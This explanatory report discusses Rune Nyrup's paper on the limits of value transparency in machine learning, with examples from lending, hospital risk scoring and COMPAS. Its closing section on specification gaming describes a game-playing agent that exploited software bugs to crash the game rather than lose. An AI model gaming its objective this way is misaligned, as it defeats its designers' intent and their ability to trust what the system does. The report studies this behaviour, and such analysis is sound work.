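# Rune Nyrup on the Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning

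## What makes a decision in machine learning value-laden

Machine learning software gets its behaviour from patterns in data rather than from rules a programmer writes. Its developers make many choices, which can favour some interests over others without anyone outside the project noticing. A common proposal is that developers should be open about these choices. In *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning*, Rune Nyrup (2022) asks how far such openness helps the people who rely on these systems or are affected by them.

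Nyrup argues that transparency helps in part. Designers can disclose how uncertain a system's outputs are and what justifies them, which values shaped its design, or how its use may affect things people care about, but he finds limits to each. Disclosing the designers' values works well only for the early step of turning a vague goal into an exact task. Even disclosing likely effects is difficult when a system finds a solution its designers didn't foresee, because the effects may still be unknown.

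The paper is eleven pages long and appeared in the journal *Philosophy of Science*. It grew out of "Philosophy of Science Meets AI Ethics", a symposium at the PSA2020/21 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association. According to Nyrup's *Curriculum Vitae*, the symposium was held in Baltimore in November 2021, with the philosophers Justin Biddle, Kate Vredenburgh and Emily Sullivan as co-organisers. Nyrup wrote the paper at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge and has been at Aarhus University since 2023. In October 2023 he presented the paper's message to general readers in *Opening the black box*, subtitled "Transparency in AI is not enough".

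### How a model comes out of data

In supervised learning, a very common kind of machine learning, developers start with examples whose answers they already know. Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will repay. It has records of past borrowers: for each borrower $i$, a list of inputs $x_i$ (income, debts, years in the same job) and a label $y_i$ that marks whether the loan came back. The developers pick a type of model, which is a formula $f_\theta$ with many adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$. They also pick a loss function $L$, which sets a penalty for each wrong prediction. Training then searches for the parameters that make the average penalty over all $n$ borrowers as small as possible:

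$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Gradient descent, a standard search method, works out which small change to each parameter would lower the average penalty, makes those changes, and repeats this many times. The developers then check the model on borrowers who were not in the training records.

The search is arithmetic, but people must first decide which past borrowers to include, whether a late repayment counts as a repayment, which type of model to use, and how heavily $L$ should penalise a loan that goes bad compared with refusing someone who would have paid. The question of whether these decisions are purely technical closely resembles one that philosophers of science had debated for decades before anyone put it to software engineers.

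### The argument from inductive risk

The value-free ideal holds that social, ethical and political values should stay out of the inner stages of scientific reasoning. Its defenders let such values guide the choice of what to study, limit experiments on human subjects and govern what society does with the results. Within the reasoning, they admit only "epistemic" values, qualities that supposedly bring a theory closer to the truth, such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity. Matthew Brown, in *For Values in Science*, reports a near consensus against the ideal among philosophers who work on science and values, although new defences keep appearing.

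*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Richard Rudner, 1953) is a classic statement of what philosophers now call the argument from inductive risk, the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from evidence. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely. Whoever accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's example is a drug that may contain a toxic ingredient. If a tester wrongly concludes that the dose is not lethal, people may die, whereas wrongly concluding that it is lethal wastes a good batch. So the tester should demand far more certainty than an inspector checking a batch of belt buckles.

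Rudner gives no formula, but the standard rule of choosing the option with the lower expected cost makes the point exact. Let $p$ be the probability that the drug is safe, $A$ the cost of releasing a toxic drug and $B$ the cost of discarding a safe one. Releasing the drug has an expected cost of $(1-p)A$ and discarding it an expected cost of $pB$, so the tester should release it only if

$$p > \frac{A}{A+B}.$$

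The threshold is 99% if a poisoning is 99 times as bad as a wasted batch, and 50% if the two are equally bad. We can use chemistry to determine $p$, but not $A$ or $B$.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists could avoid this problem by not accepting hypotheses. They could report the probability and leave the decision to someone else. Rudner had already answered this proposal by arguing that to report that the probability is $p$ is to accept the hypothesis that it is $p$, which may also be wrong. As Gabbrielle Johnson recounts in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, defenders of the ideal reply that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis, so the regress never starts.

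Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) offered a better reply, because it does not depend on what "accepting" means. Researchers risk error long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method and when they classify and interpret their data. Douglas's main case is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and came to different tumour counts. The seven experts of 1990, whom a contractor had assembled at the paper industry's request, resorted to majority votes. Treating doubtful growths as harmless makes dioxins look safer than they may be, which could harm public health, while treating them as cancerous may burden industry with needless regulation. A regulator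 who receives only the final counts, even with a probability attached, cannot undo the pathologists' choice.

In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values may help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but that they may not treat a value as itself a reason to believe a claim.

Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, extended the debate to machine learning by examining algorithms that estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Biddle argues that designing such an algorithm requires human decisions about trade-offs, which reflect values, so the software is value-laden in much the same way as human decision-making. Johnson makes the more abstract claim that even a superhuman engineer, immune to commercial pressure, could not build a value-free algorithm for use in the real world. Any program that generalises from known cases to new ones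 can make mistakes, and the error rate that people should tolerate depends on the use. Recognising human shapes with 70% accuracy is good enough for switching on office lights, but not for a self-driving car.

Johnson also argues that engineers cannot keep social values out of their decisions by appealing only to epistemic values, such as simplicity. In 1992 the US drug regulator approved the sleeping pill Ambien with one recommended dose for both sexes, after trials that ignored average differences in metabolism between men and women. Two decades later, researchers found that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should have. On Johnson's reading, the preference for simplicity had brought in the social assumption that the male body is the standard case.

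### Nyrup's definition

Nyrup calls a decision *contingent* when someone with the same evidence, background information, methods and equipment could reasonably have made it differently. He calls a contingent decision *value-laden* when the reasonable alternatives differ in their potential impact on things we value.

Both conditions exclude some decisions. If the bank's developers discover that one column of their data is a copying error, the only reasonable course is to drop it, so that decision is not value-laden in this sense, however many applicants it affects. The choice between two programming libraries that compute identical results is contingent but makes no difference to applicants, so it is not value-laden either. The choice of penalty for bad loans meets both conditions. A heavier penalty protects the bank but turns away more people who would have repaid, and the developers cannot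 determine the right balance from the records of past borrowers. The finished model is value-laden in a derived sense, because a different decision would have produced a model with different potential effects.

Nyrup's example comes from research for public policy. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to receive an intervention or go without it, then compare the two groups. The method is good at detecting an effect on the population as a whole but relatively poor at revealing who gains and who loses. For instance, a training scheme might raise average earnings by £100 a month. That could mean everyone gained £100, or that half the trainees gained £300 and the other half lost £100. The difference between the group averages is the same in both cases, and because nobody belongs to both groups, the results don't directly show how much any individual gained.

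A government that cares only about average earnings has what it needs. One that gives priority to the worst-off does not, and if most researchers run trials of this kind, it will struggle to find the evidence elsewhere. The researchers may have had sound methodological reasons for their choice and no opinion about equality, yet their preference makes some policies easier to support than others. (The effect here comes from many researchers choosing alike. A single trial would hardly matter.)

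The omission of intentions is deliberate. In *On "Value-Laden" Science*, Zina Ward (2021) distinguished four ways in which values bear on a choice, and Ward's handbook chapter *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?* gives examples. Values can motivate a choice, as when a parasitologist studies chestnut blight because it devastated her home town. They can also justify a choice, whatever the chooser's motives. Human health, for example, justifies funding research on the COVID-19 spike protein over a count of the ants in a garden. Values can also influence a choice indirectly. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health, worried that biomedical research had long excluded female organisms, adopted a policy encouraging researchers to collect data and break it down by sex. The policy has since shaped the work of scientists who may not be thinking about equality. Finally, a choice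 can affect something of value. When local governments base evacuation orders on a model of storm surges, the modellers' choices can affect whether people survive.

Nyrup uses "value-laden" for impact alone. He states this restriction without arguing for it, but it fits his concern with the people who rely on a result, because what happens to them does not depend on what its makers were thinking. Some philosophers hold that scientists could always avoid value judgements by choosing at random among the options that the evidence leaves open. Ward grants that random choice can keep values out of the scientist's motives for picking one option over another, but points out that it does not remove the choice's impact. If the bank's developers set the penalty for bad loans at random, the applicants the model rejected would be no better off.

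### Is the definition too easy to satisfy?

A definition this wide risks making nearly everything value-laden. In *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025), Tom Sterkenburg quotes Ward, who calls it "basically tautological" that choices which run inductive risk affect goods in the world, since errors in such choices have practical consequences by definition. Sterkenburg extends the point to machine learning, where systems in use start from real problems and have real consequences, so a causal reading makes all of them value-laden. Sterkenburg therefore turns to the reasons that motivate or justify the design of learning algorithms, and finds that many of them are epistemic. Sterkenburg thinks that some arguments for value-ladenness, including Johnson's, reach their conclusion too quickly, but agrees that engineers inevitably make other value judgements when they put epistemic considerations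 into practice.

Nyrup acknowledges that few philosophers would deny that many scientific decisions are value-laden in his sense, though explaining exactly how is often not trivial. Philosophers disagree about how to manage this value-ladenness.

The concession does little to weaken Nyrup's account. People learn little from hearing that a lending model affects people, but a good deal from hearing that it turns away two reliable borrowers for every default it prevents. Sterkenburg, like Ward, accepts that tracing particular effects of this kind is worth the effort. However, Nyrup's definition does not address the question on which Johnson and Sterkenburg differ, which is what underdetermination by evidence proves about the reasons behind a design. Calling a decision value-laden in Nyrup's sense also does not imply criticism of anyone for making it.

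### Why disclosure looked like the remedy

According to Nyrup, value-laden decisions become a problem when they shape a result in ways that are unclear to the people relying on it. A policy maker who reads only randomised trials may never learn that the preference for trials has made some aims harder to pursue. A loan officer who uses the bank's model may not know that anyone had to choose a penalty. Both are non-experts in the relevant sense, which covers anyone who relies on a result or is affected by it without having made it. Non-experts cannot properly decide which values to put first, because earlier choices have already favoured some values and they cannot see which.

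Advocates proposed transparency as the remedy. If the makers explained the uncertainties in their work, or the values at stake in it, non-experts could use, adjust or reject the work according to their own priorities. Advocates say this promotes autonomy, people's ability to direct their own decisions by their own values, and democratic legitimacy, which a decision has when those subject to it have reason to accept it. Nyrup attributes both claims to the advocates, citing the philosopher Kevin Elliott, and does not himself argue that disclosure achieves either benefit.

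## Three kinds of transparency and what each discloses

Nyrup takes transparency to mean giving non-experts relevant information, which involves at least two things. Someone must convey the information to the right audience or make it accessible to them, which he calls *openness*. That audience must also be able to understand and use it, which he calls *comprehensibility*. Both depend on *explicitness*, which means that the communicator is aware of the information and can put it into suitable words.

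A bank could easily meet one condition and miss another. If it posted its lending model's code and parameters online, it would be open, but few applicants would learn anything from them. If its developers had never noticed that their choice of penalty affects who gets a loan, they couldn't tell anyone, even if they wanted to.

In *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency*, Metzen distinguishes "mere transparency", which requires only that information be available, from "publicity", which requires that the audience can understand it. The British government achieved mere transparency when, after criticism early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it disclosed the members and minutes of its scientific advisory group. Nyrup's definition of transparency includes comprehensibility, so it requires something close to publicity.

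### Reporting the uncertainty

Epistemic transparency means telling non-experts about the uncertainties and justifications behind a decision or output. Nyrup's main example is a proposal by the philosopher Gregor Betz, who defends the value-free ideal. Betz thinks scientists should assert only what is beyond reasonable doubt and state everything else as a "hedged hypothesis" that makes clear the kind and degree of uncertainty.

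*To Hedge or Not to Hedge* (Ward and Creel 2024) illustrates this with the claim that COVID-19 vaccines reduce the risk of asymptomatic infection. Scientists who assert this outright take on inductive risk. They could instead say that the vaccines reduce this risk *if* asymptomatic and symptomatic infections respond similarly to vaccination, give a range of estimates, or say only that the vaccines may reduce it. Betz believes that enough hedging can make a scientific claim about as certain as "coal burns", and that nobody then needs to weigh the consequences of error.

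For contingent choices of method, Betz says scientists should analyse as many of the options as possible and report what follows from each. The pathologists who disagreed about the rats' livers, for example, could have published a tumour count for every reasonable way of classifying the doubtful growths. Regulators would then have decided for themselves how cautious to be. Betz thinks democracy requires elected decision makers to supply the values and scientists to supply the facts.

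Nyrup argues that the strategy has difficulty meeting each of his conditions. Openness is limited because scientists make too many contingent choices to analyse and communicate more than a small fraction of them. If the bank's developers faced ten choices with two reasonable options each, they would have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible models to train and report on, and with twenty such choices they would have more than a million.

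An accurate statement of uncertainty can be hard to understand because it may need technical language. Betz himself mentions imprecise probabilities (ranges of probability in place of single numbers) and fuzzy logic. Plain language doesn't always help. Ward and Creel imagine a forecast that the average surface temperature will change by between −5°C and 15°C over the next century. This is easy to understand and almost certainly true, but the range is too wide for planning flood defences.

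Experts cannot always make what they know explicit. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen gives the example of a skilled paediatrician who can tell at a glance that a baby is ill, from an intuitive combination of skin tone, movement, eye contact and other cues. Beginners follow explicit rules, but with experience people develop perceptions that they can't easily turn into clear arguments. Nguyen also warns that pressure to justify themselves to outsiders can change what experts do. Some will invent reasons to give the public, while others will take only actions that outsiders can understand, and so end up reasoning like beginners.

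Nguyen is more favourable to transparency for machine-learning developers. One of his cases is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will offend again. Including data on defendants' social and economic status makes the predictions more accurate but seems to violate equality under the law. Developers have no special expertise in resolving this conflict, so outsiders who scrutinise their choice are not overriding expert judgement about fairness. But developers do know how to encode different ideas of fairness in software, and Nguyen regards the division of expertise in such cases as an enormously difficult problem.

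Betz presents full disclosure of uncertainty as an ideal. Nyrup accepts this, but points out that it leaves open what scientists should do about the choices they can't report.

### Explainable AI

Machine learning makes transparency harder still, because a large model may have billions of parameters and the effect of one input often depends on the values of many others. Explainable AI techniques are meant to make such a model, or its individual outputs, understandable to people.

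Many of these techniques rely on sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input and seeing how much the output moves. For an applicant with inputs $x$, the effect of raising input $j$ by an amount $\delta$ is

$$\Delta_j = f_\theta(x + \delta e_j) - f_\theta(x),$$

where $e_j$ is a list with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, so that all the other inputs stay fixed. Suppose the bank lends to anyone with at least a 70% predicted chance of repaying, and the model gives one applicant 62%. If £5,000 more income would raise this to 71%, while another year in the same job would raise it only to 63%, income matters more here. Developers can rank the inputs in this way. For a model that classifies images, they can colour each part of the picture by its effect, which produces a heatmap.

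A counterfactual explanation describes a change, usually a small one, that would have altered the decision. The bank might tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if her income had been £34,500 instead of £30,000.

Other techniques estimate how uncertain a prediction is. In an ensemble, developers train several versions of a model, for instance from different random starting points, and compare their predictions. Five versions might give one applicant chances of 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64%, and another 35, 50, 55, 80 and 90%. Both sets average 62%, but the second average is much less certain because the predictions vary more.

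Nyrup counts most current explainable AI tools as epistemic transparency, because they concern the justifications and uncertainties behind a system's predictions. Many come close to what Betz recommends, since they test how much an answer depends on particular factors and report the remaining doubt. They also serve a similar purpose, as Nyrup thinks the most important reason for using them is to let people judge whether the basis for a system's decisions is acceptable to them.

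Betz, however, wants scientists to vary their own methodological choices, whereas the bank's sensitivity analysis varies an applicant's details and leaves the model unchanged. This difference matters for value-laden decisions. Even the five models in the ensemble share the same training records and penalty for bad loans. If the developers had counted every late repayment as a default, all five would have learned from that decision, and their close agreement about an applicant would not reveal it.

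Nyrup gives three reasons why these tools cannot be "the whole of the story". The tools examine only a small subset of the possible alternatives, and may misleadingly suggest that the same factors would matter in similar cases. For example, an extra £4,500 would have secured this applicant's loan, but someone with the same income and larger debts might need far more. Some audiences also lack the training to interpret probabilities or technical definitions of counterfactuals.

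His third reason is that people need background knowledge to evaluate an explanation. Suppose the bank's model favours people who apply in the morning, and an explanation correctly identifies the hour as decisive. To judge whether that is acceptable, a loan officer would need to know why the hour predicts repayment and whom the pattern harms (perhaps people who work night shifts). Developers often use machine learning because it can find correlations that nobody yet understands. The paediatrician has knowledge that she struggles to express, whereas there may be nobody with the knowledge needed to judge the bank's model.

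In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk adds the political objection that counterfactual explanations promise to empower individuals but create problematic relationships of dependence among citizens, officials and AI experts. Nyrup reaches the milder conclusion that explainable AI can help people deal with value-laden systems as long as they do not rely on it alone.

### Disclosing the values

Value transparency permits experts to make value-laden decisions, provided that they tell non-experts about the values involved. Nyrup takes several reasons for it from Elliott's *A Taxonomy of Transparency in Science* (2020). Transparency can warn people that relying on a result may promote values they reject. For instance, a government that learns how little randomised trials reveal about who gains and who loses can look for other evidence or ask for a new analysis. Transparency can also let non-experts influence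 decisions before researchers make them, and it supports other measures, such as consulting the people a project may affect.

Elliott's taxonomy has eight dimensions, including a disclosure's purpose, audience, content, timing and dangers. According to Metzen, Elliott distinguishes disclosing the values or other factors that influenced a judgement from disclosing the judgement's implications. A similar distinction is central to Nyrup's argument.

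*Retrospective* value transparency means telling non-experts which values motivated or influenced a decision. It corresponds to two of Ward's four senses of "value-laden" (conscious motives and causal influences). *Prospective* value transparency, which corresponds to the other two, means telling non-experts how relying on a decision or product may affect things they value, and which values would justify relying on it.

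Retrospective and prospective transparency can disclose different things about the same model, as the bank's model can illustrate. Suppose the developers want to protect applicants from prejudice, so they remove postcodes and all information about families. The trained model then relies more heavily on years in the same job and rejects many reliable applicants who recently spent time at home with small children. In a retrospective notice, the bank would truthfully say that the developers removed the data to treat everyone equally. A parent returning to work would find this reassuring, but would be better served by a prospective notice that the model often rejects reliable people with gaps in their employment.

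Now suppose the developers add records of rent payments solely because the bank wants more customers who will pay interest. As a result, tenants who have never borrowed, and whom other banks refuse, can get affordable loans. The bank's motive is not admirable, so a tenant who heard only about it might go elsewhere and do worse.

A prospective notice can also include the values that would justify using the model. If the model turns away two reliable borrowers for every default it prevents, then, ignoring other effects, using it is justified only for someone who thinks a default is more than twice as bad as a wrongful refusal. The bank's shareholders may well think so, but a charity that lends to poor families may not. Both can decide whether the model's use is justified by their own values without knowing what the developers believed.

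Nyrup thinks that, in many cases, the values non-experts risk promoting are what matter directly to them. Knowing someone's motives, for example from a conflict-of-interest statement, is at most an indirect guide to those values. Prospective value transparency is also less demanding in one respect than it may seem, because the bank needn't explain how its model produces its effects, as long as it explains the conclusions of that analysis in terms people can understand.

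Explicitness is harder, because somebody has to predict the consequences of a decision before describing them. Value words can also mislead. Suppose the bank calls its model "fair", meaning that it refuses reliable homeowners and reliable tenants at the same rate. Suppose also that 80 of 100 homeowners and 60 of 100 tenants would repay. If the model refuses a tenth of the reliable people in each group and everyone who would default, it approves 72 homeowners and 54 tenants. A tenant who took "fair" to mean equal approval rates would misunderstand the announcement, even though it was true by the bank's definition. Nyrup has the same worry about words such as "justice", "freedom" and "health".

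Critics also object that experts make too many value judgements to report, and that non-experts could not trace the effects of each. Intemann (2024), in *Value transparency and promoting warranted trust in science communication*, replies that experts need disclose only judgements that might be significantly relevant to their audience's decisions. Similarly, doctors have a duty to tell patients the truth but not to recite every detail of a diagnosis. This is a good answer to the objection that there are too many judgements to report, but experts must still work out which ones could matter to the audience, and that requires some of the same foresight as prospective value transparency.

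### What existing proposals would disclose

Nyrup classifies two proposals for documenting machine-learning systems. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas want designers to record the values and constraints that shaped their understanding of the problem, how these affected the model, and how its outputs inform final decisions. Nyrup calls this retrospective value transparency because the proposal emphasizes the values that motivate design choices, although the last item also covers how people use the finished system.

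In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), Joshua Kroll rejects the idea that machine-learning systems are uniquely mysterious. Kroll argues that people can always understand a technology through its design and goals, and through its inputs, outputs and outcomes. Kroll therefore recommends that organisations assess and monitor a system's impacts against well-defined criteria. Nyrup finds elements of prospective value transparency here, though the part about design and goals is closer to the retrospective kind.

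Nyrup does not discuss the documents that follow; this report applies his distinction to them. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues (2019) propose that each model come with a short document describing its intended use, the data behind it and its performance for different groups of people. Most of this information provides epistemic transparency. But a high error rate for one group gives its members some idea of what the model may do to them, particularly if the card also explains how an error would harm them.

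*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021), proposes a similar document for datasets. Its questions about why someone created a dataset and who paid for it are retrospective, while those about unsuitable uses are prospective.

Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò (2021), in *Transparency as Design Publicity*, use "value transparency" more narrowly than Nyrup, to mean making accessible the goals, norms and standards that designers built into a system. They use "translation transparency" for disclosing how designers turned a goal into something measurable. For example, a company that wants to predict which customers will leave might define leaving as a year without spending anything, or as a year without using any of its services, including free ones. Both disclosures are mainly retrospective in Nyrup's terms, so a company could achieve "value transparency"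 in this narrower sense without disclosing the system's side effects.

The European Union's AI Act combines all three kinds. Makers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, must prepare technical documentation. It must cover "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", which is largely retrospective, and "the foreseeable unintended outcomes", which is prospective. It must also state how accurate the system is for specific groups, which is epistemic. But this documentation is for regulators and certifying bodies, and it fails the test of openness for loan applicants because the Act gives them no general right to read it.

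When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set August 2026 as the start date for these duties for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as credit scoring. Since August 2025, companies releasing new general-purpose models, except some open-source ones, have had a related duty to document their design choices and the reasons for them, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request.

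*AI Transparency*, a recent brief from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, calls on Congress to make the largest AI developers publish their systems' training objectives and "intended values". It also calls for frontier developers to publish test results and critical security incidents. The think tank worries that chatbots have a left-wing bias, and wants consumers to be able to compare products and switch.

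The brief acknowledges that political bias need not be deliberate, and may come from the training data or from the people who rate a model's answers. A list of intended values would not reveal a bias that nobody intended. The test results would be more useful, provided the developers had tested for that bias.

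## What disclosure reveals about three sources of value-ladenness

Nyrup examines three ways in which values get into machine-learning systems. One is inductive risk, familiar from the debate about science. The others are problem formulation, the work of turning a vague goal into a fully specified task, and specification gaming, which happens when a system satisfies the formal specification of its task in a way its designers did not want. Nyrup presents his argument in ordinary prose, but one can number its steps:

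1. Values enter machine-learning systems through problem formulation, inductive risk and specification gaming.
2. Retrospective value transparency reveals only what designers chose, why they chose it and what they could foresee.
3. Designers' choices and reasons are good evidence of the values at stake in problem formulation, partial evidence in inductive risk, and very poor evidence in specification gaming.
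4. So retrospective transparency works well for problem formulation, partly for inductive risk and hardly at all for specification gaming.
5. Prospective value transparency reaches further because it concerns effects, but someone has to notice an effect before anyone can disclose it.
6. A system that finds surprising solutions may have effects that people fail to notice or cannot explain.
7. So prospective transparency has limits too, and specification gaming exposes them most clearly.

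Steps 4 and 7 are conclusions. Steps 3 and 6 are the most open to doubt, because they make factual claims about how machine-learning projects go.

### Problem formulation

A manager who asks a colleague to find good job applicants can leave most of what "good" means unsaid, but developers have to make it explicit by deciding what the system should predict, which records will represent that target, how to measure success and which errors to penalise.

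The hiring example comes from *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019). An employer may want personable sales staff, but "personable" is hard to define and harder to measure. Sales figures are easier to monitor, so the employer may define a good employee as one with high predicted sales. Nyrup adds that managers could instead label CVs by hand for qualities such as teamwork. Their judgements would be closer to what the company wants, but such judgements are rarely fully reliable and could reproduce social biases. So the designers must choose between predicting sales fairly reliably and poorly predicting the qualities the company actually wants.

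Nyrup thinks asking designers works here because the values are "relatively close to the surface". If they explain their goal, why they translated it into sales figures and what drawbacks the alternatives had, an applicant can work out that the system gives little weight to teamwork. The designers need not have seen this as a value judgement.

"Financial-aid leveraging" at American universities is an even clearer example. A university predicts how large a discount each applicant would need to enrol. Passi and Barocas quote a description of how it might split one $20,000 scholarship for a needy student into four smaller ones for wealthier students, who would pay the rest of their tuition. This would bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. Anyone who learns what the model predicts can see that it serves the university's financial interests.

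Most projects are messier. During six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, including a project on car loans, Passi and Barocas found that the people involved kept renegotiating the problem and rarely had explicit moral considerations in mind. The goal depended on the available data as much as it guided which data the team chose. If someone asked such a team why it had used sales figures, the honest answer might be that the company already had them. Applicants would still learn from this that nobody had weighed sales against teamwork.

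Nyrup is right that asking designers reveals which goal they put first, but their answers can reveal much less about who loses from that choice. Passi and Barocas describe three ways in which the choice of target can disadvantage a group: the target may be unevenly distributed, the records may measure it less accurately for some people, or it may be harder to predict for them. Suppose a company gives its best sales territories to men. Its sales figures would then understate what women can do, and designers who did not know about the territories could not disclose this.

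### Setting a price on errors

Inductive risk also has a part that designers can easily state. Suppose a hospital offers extra care to patients with high needs, and a model gives each patient a probability $p$ of having them. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a false positive, enrolling someone who does not need the programme, and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative, leaving out someone who does. The rule for the possibly toxic drug applies here too, so the hospital should enrol the patient when

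$$pC_{FN} > (1-p)C_{FP}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed case is four times as bad as the other error, the threshold falls to $1/(1+4) = 0.2$, and a patient with a 30% chance of high needs now gets a place.

Designers can disclose the ratio in one sentence, and a hospital that disagrees with it can change the threshold. Designers can also disclose which statistical measure of fairness they used, such as equal false positive rates for different groups. Nyrup accepts that retrospective transparency covers choices like these, but he worries that all these fairness measures treat the labels in the data as the truth.

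Suppose the hospital has no direct record of need, so the developers label patients high-need if their care is expensive. Groups A and B each have 100 patients who really have high needs, but people in group B find it harder to see a doctor. The spending label marks 90 of these patients in group A and only 60 in group B. For simplicity, assume the label marks nobody who is well and the model reproduces it perfectly.

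| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with high needs | 100 | 100 |
| Patients the label marks | 90 | 60 |
| Patients the model selects | 90 | 60 |
| Misses when tested against the label | 0% | 0% |
| Misses when tested against real need | 10% | 40% |

The model would look flawless to the developers and seem to treat both groups equally. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 might not help either, because a model that matches the label this well could give the missing patients a probability close to zero. Passi and Barocas point out that when the same process has mislabelled both the training data and the test data, developers cannot know when the model is making mistakes. Finding the problem requires a separate measure of need.

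### The cost of care as a measure of illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), had separate measures for a real system, an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind assess about 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and linked them to insurance claims and medical records. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

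The algorithm did not use race as an input, and its label was the total cost of a patient's care. It was close to unbiased in predicting that cost. At the median risk score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and care for White patients $4,995.

The researchers found a racial gap when they looked at health. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses also depends on seeing a doctor, but the researchers checked laboratory results and vital signs too. Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on those who were Black. The score therefore predicted cost accurately but understated how ill Black patients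 were relative to White patients. In a simulation that removed the gap in health between Black and White patients with equal scores, the Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of those ranked highest-risk by the model that predicted total cost, and 26.7% by the model that predicted active chronic conditions. Nyrup warns that more direct measures of need could raise the overall error rate if the data are sparser. The loss was modest in this case, with the chronic conditions model's highest-ranked patients accounting for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's. The chronic conditions model was better at finding illness.

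The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. A label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Nyrup treats this case as an example of inductive risk, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues discuss the choice of label as problem formulation. Both descriptions fit, which makes it hard to rank the three sources neatly. Predicting costs was standard across the industry, and a truthful notice that the algorithm did so would have been retrospective transparency about a problem formulation, supposedly the easy case. But a hospital reading that notice would not have learned that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. Researchers had known for at least two decades that health systems spend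 less on Black patients with the same needs, so a reader familiar with their work might have guessed this. Other readers would have needed prospective transparency, which nobody could have provided without comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score.

### COMPAS and the problem of finding better data

Nyrup's other example is COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), by the American investigative newsroom ProPublica, describes how its journalists obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had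 rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

The vendor, Equivant, objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that these statistics don't account for the different rates at which the two groups reoffend. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. Among those rated medium or high risk, the figures were 63% and 59%, so the rating was about equally reliable for both groups. When rearrest rates differ, a score that is equally reliable in this sense will usually produce more false positives in the group with the higher rate. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, a 2019 recheck, found that a mistake in the dataset had inflated the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

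So the two sides disagree mainly about which kind of equality matters, and a vendor could disclose its position on that. The labels are a harder problem. Nyrup says ProPublica tried to find out whether defendants had committed new crimes, but it measured new arrests. Passi and Barocas use arrests as an example of a label that misrepresents crime along racial lines. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, the records will understate how many white defendants reoffended. ProPublica tested the score against what happened later, as prospective transparency requires, but its outcome data came from the same criminal justice system. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare bills with blood tests, but crime has no comparable independent measure.

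### Specification gaming

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They compare it to a student who copies someone else's homework to get a good mark. One of Nyrup's examples is a game-playing agent that exploited software bugs to crash the game when it was about to lose. Crashing the game avoids any penalty the designers set for losing.

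This meets Nyrup's definition of value-ladenness even though nobody chose the outcome, because the designers chose the specification, and a reasonable alternative (one that penalised crashes, say) would have had different effects. The definition does not require designers to know what effects their choice will have. Because they may not know, asking them would be little use. They could say truthfully that they wanted the agent to avoid losing, and a listener would learn nothing about crashes.

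Nyrup's second example is a system for classifying skin lesions that associated rulers with cancer. He cites a 2017 article in The Daily Beast, in which the Stanford dermatologist Roberto Novoa explained that dermatologists tend to measure a lesion only when it worries them, so photographs with rulers were more likely to show cancer. *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017), published in *Nature*, presented the classifier, which Novoa's team had trained on about 129,000 images.

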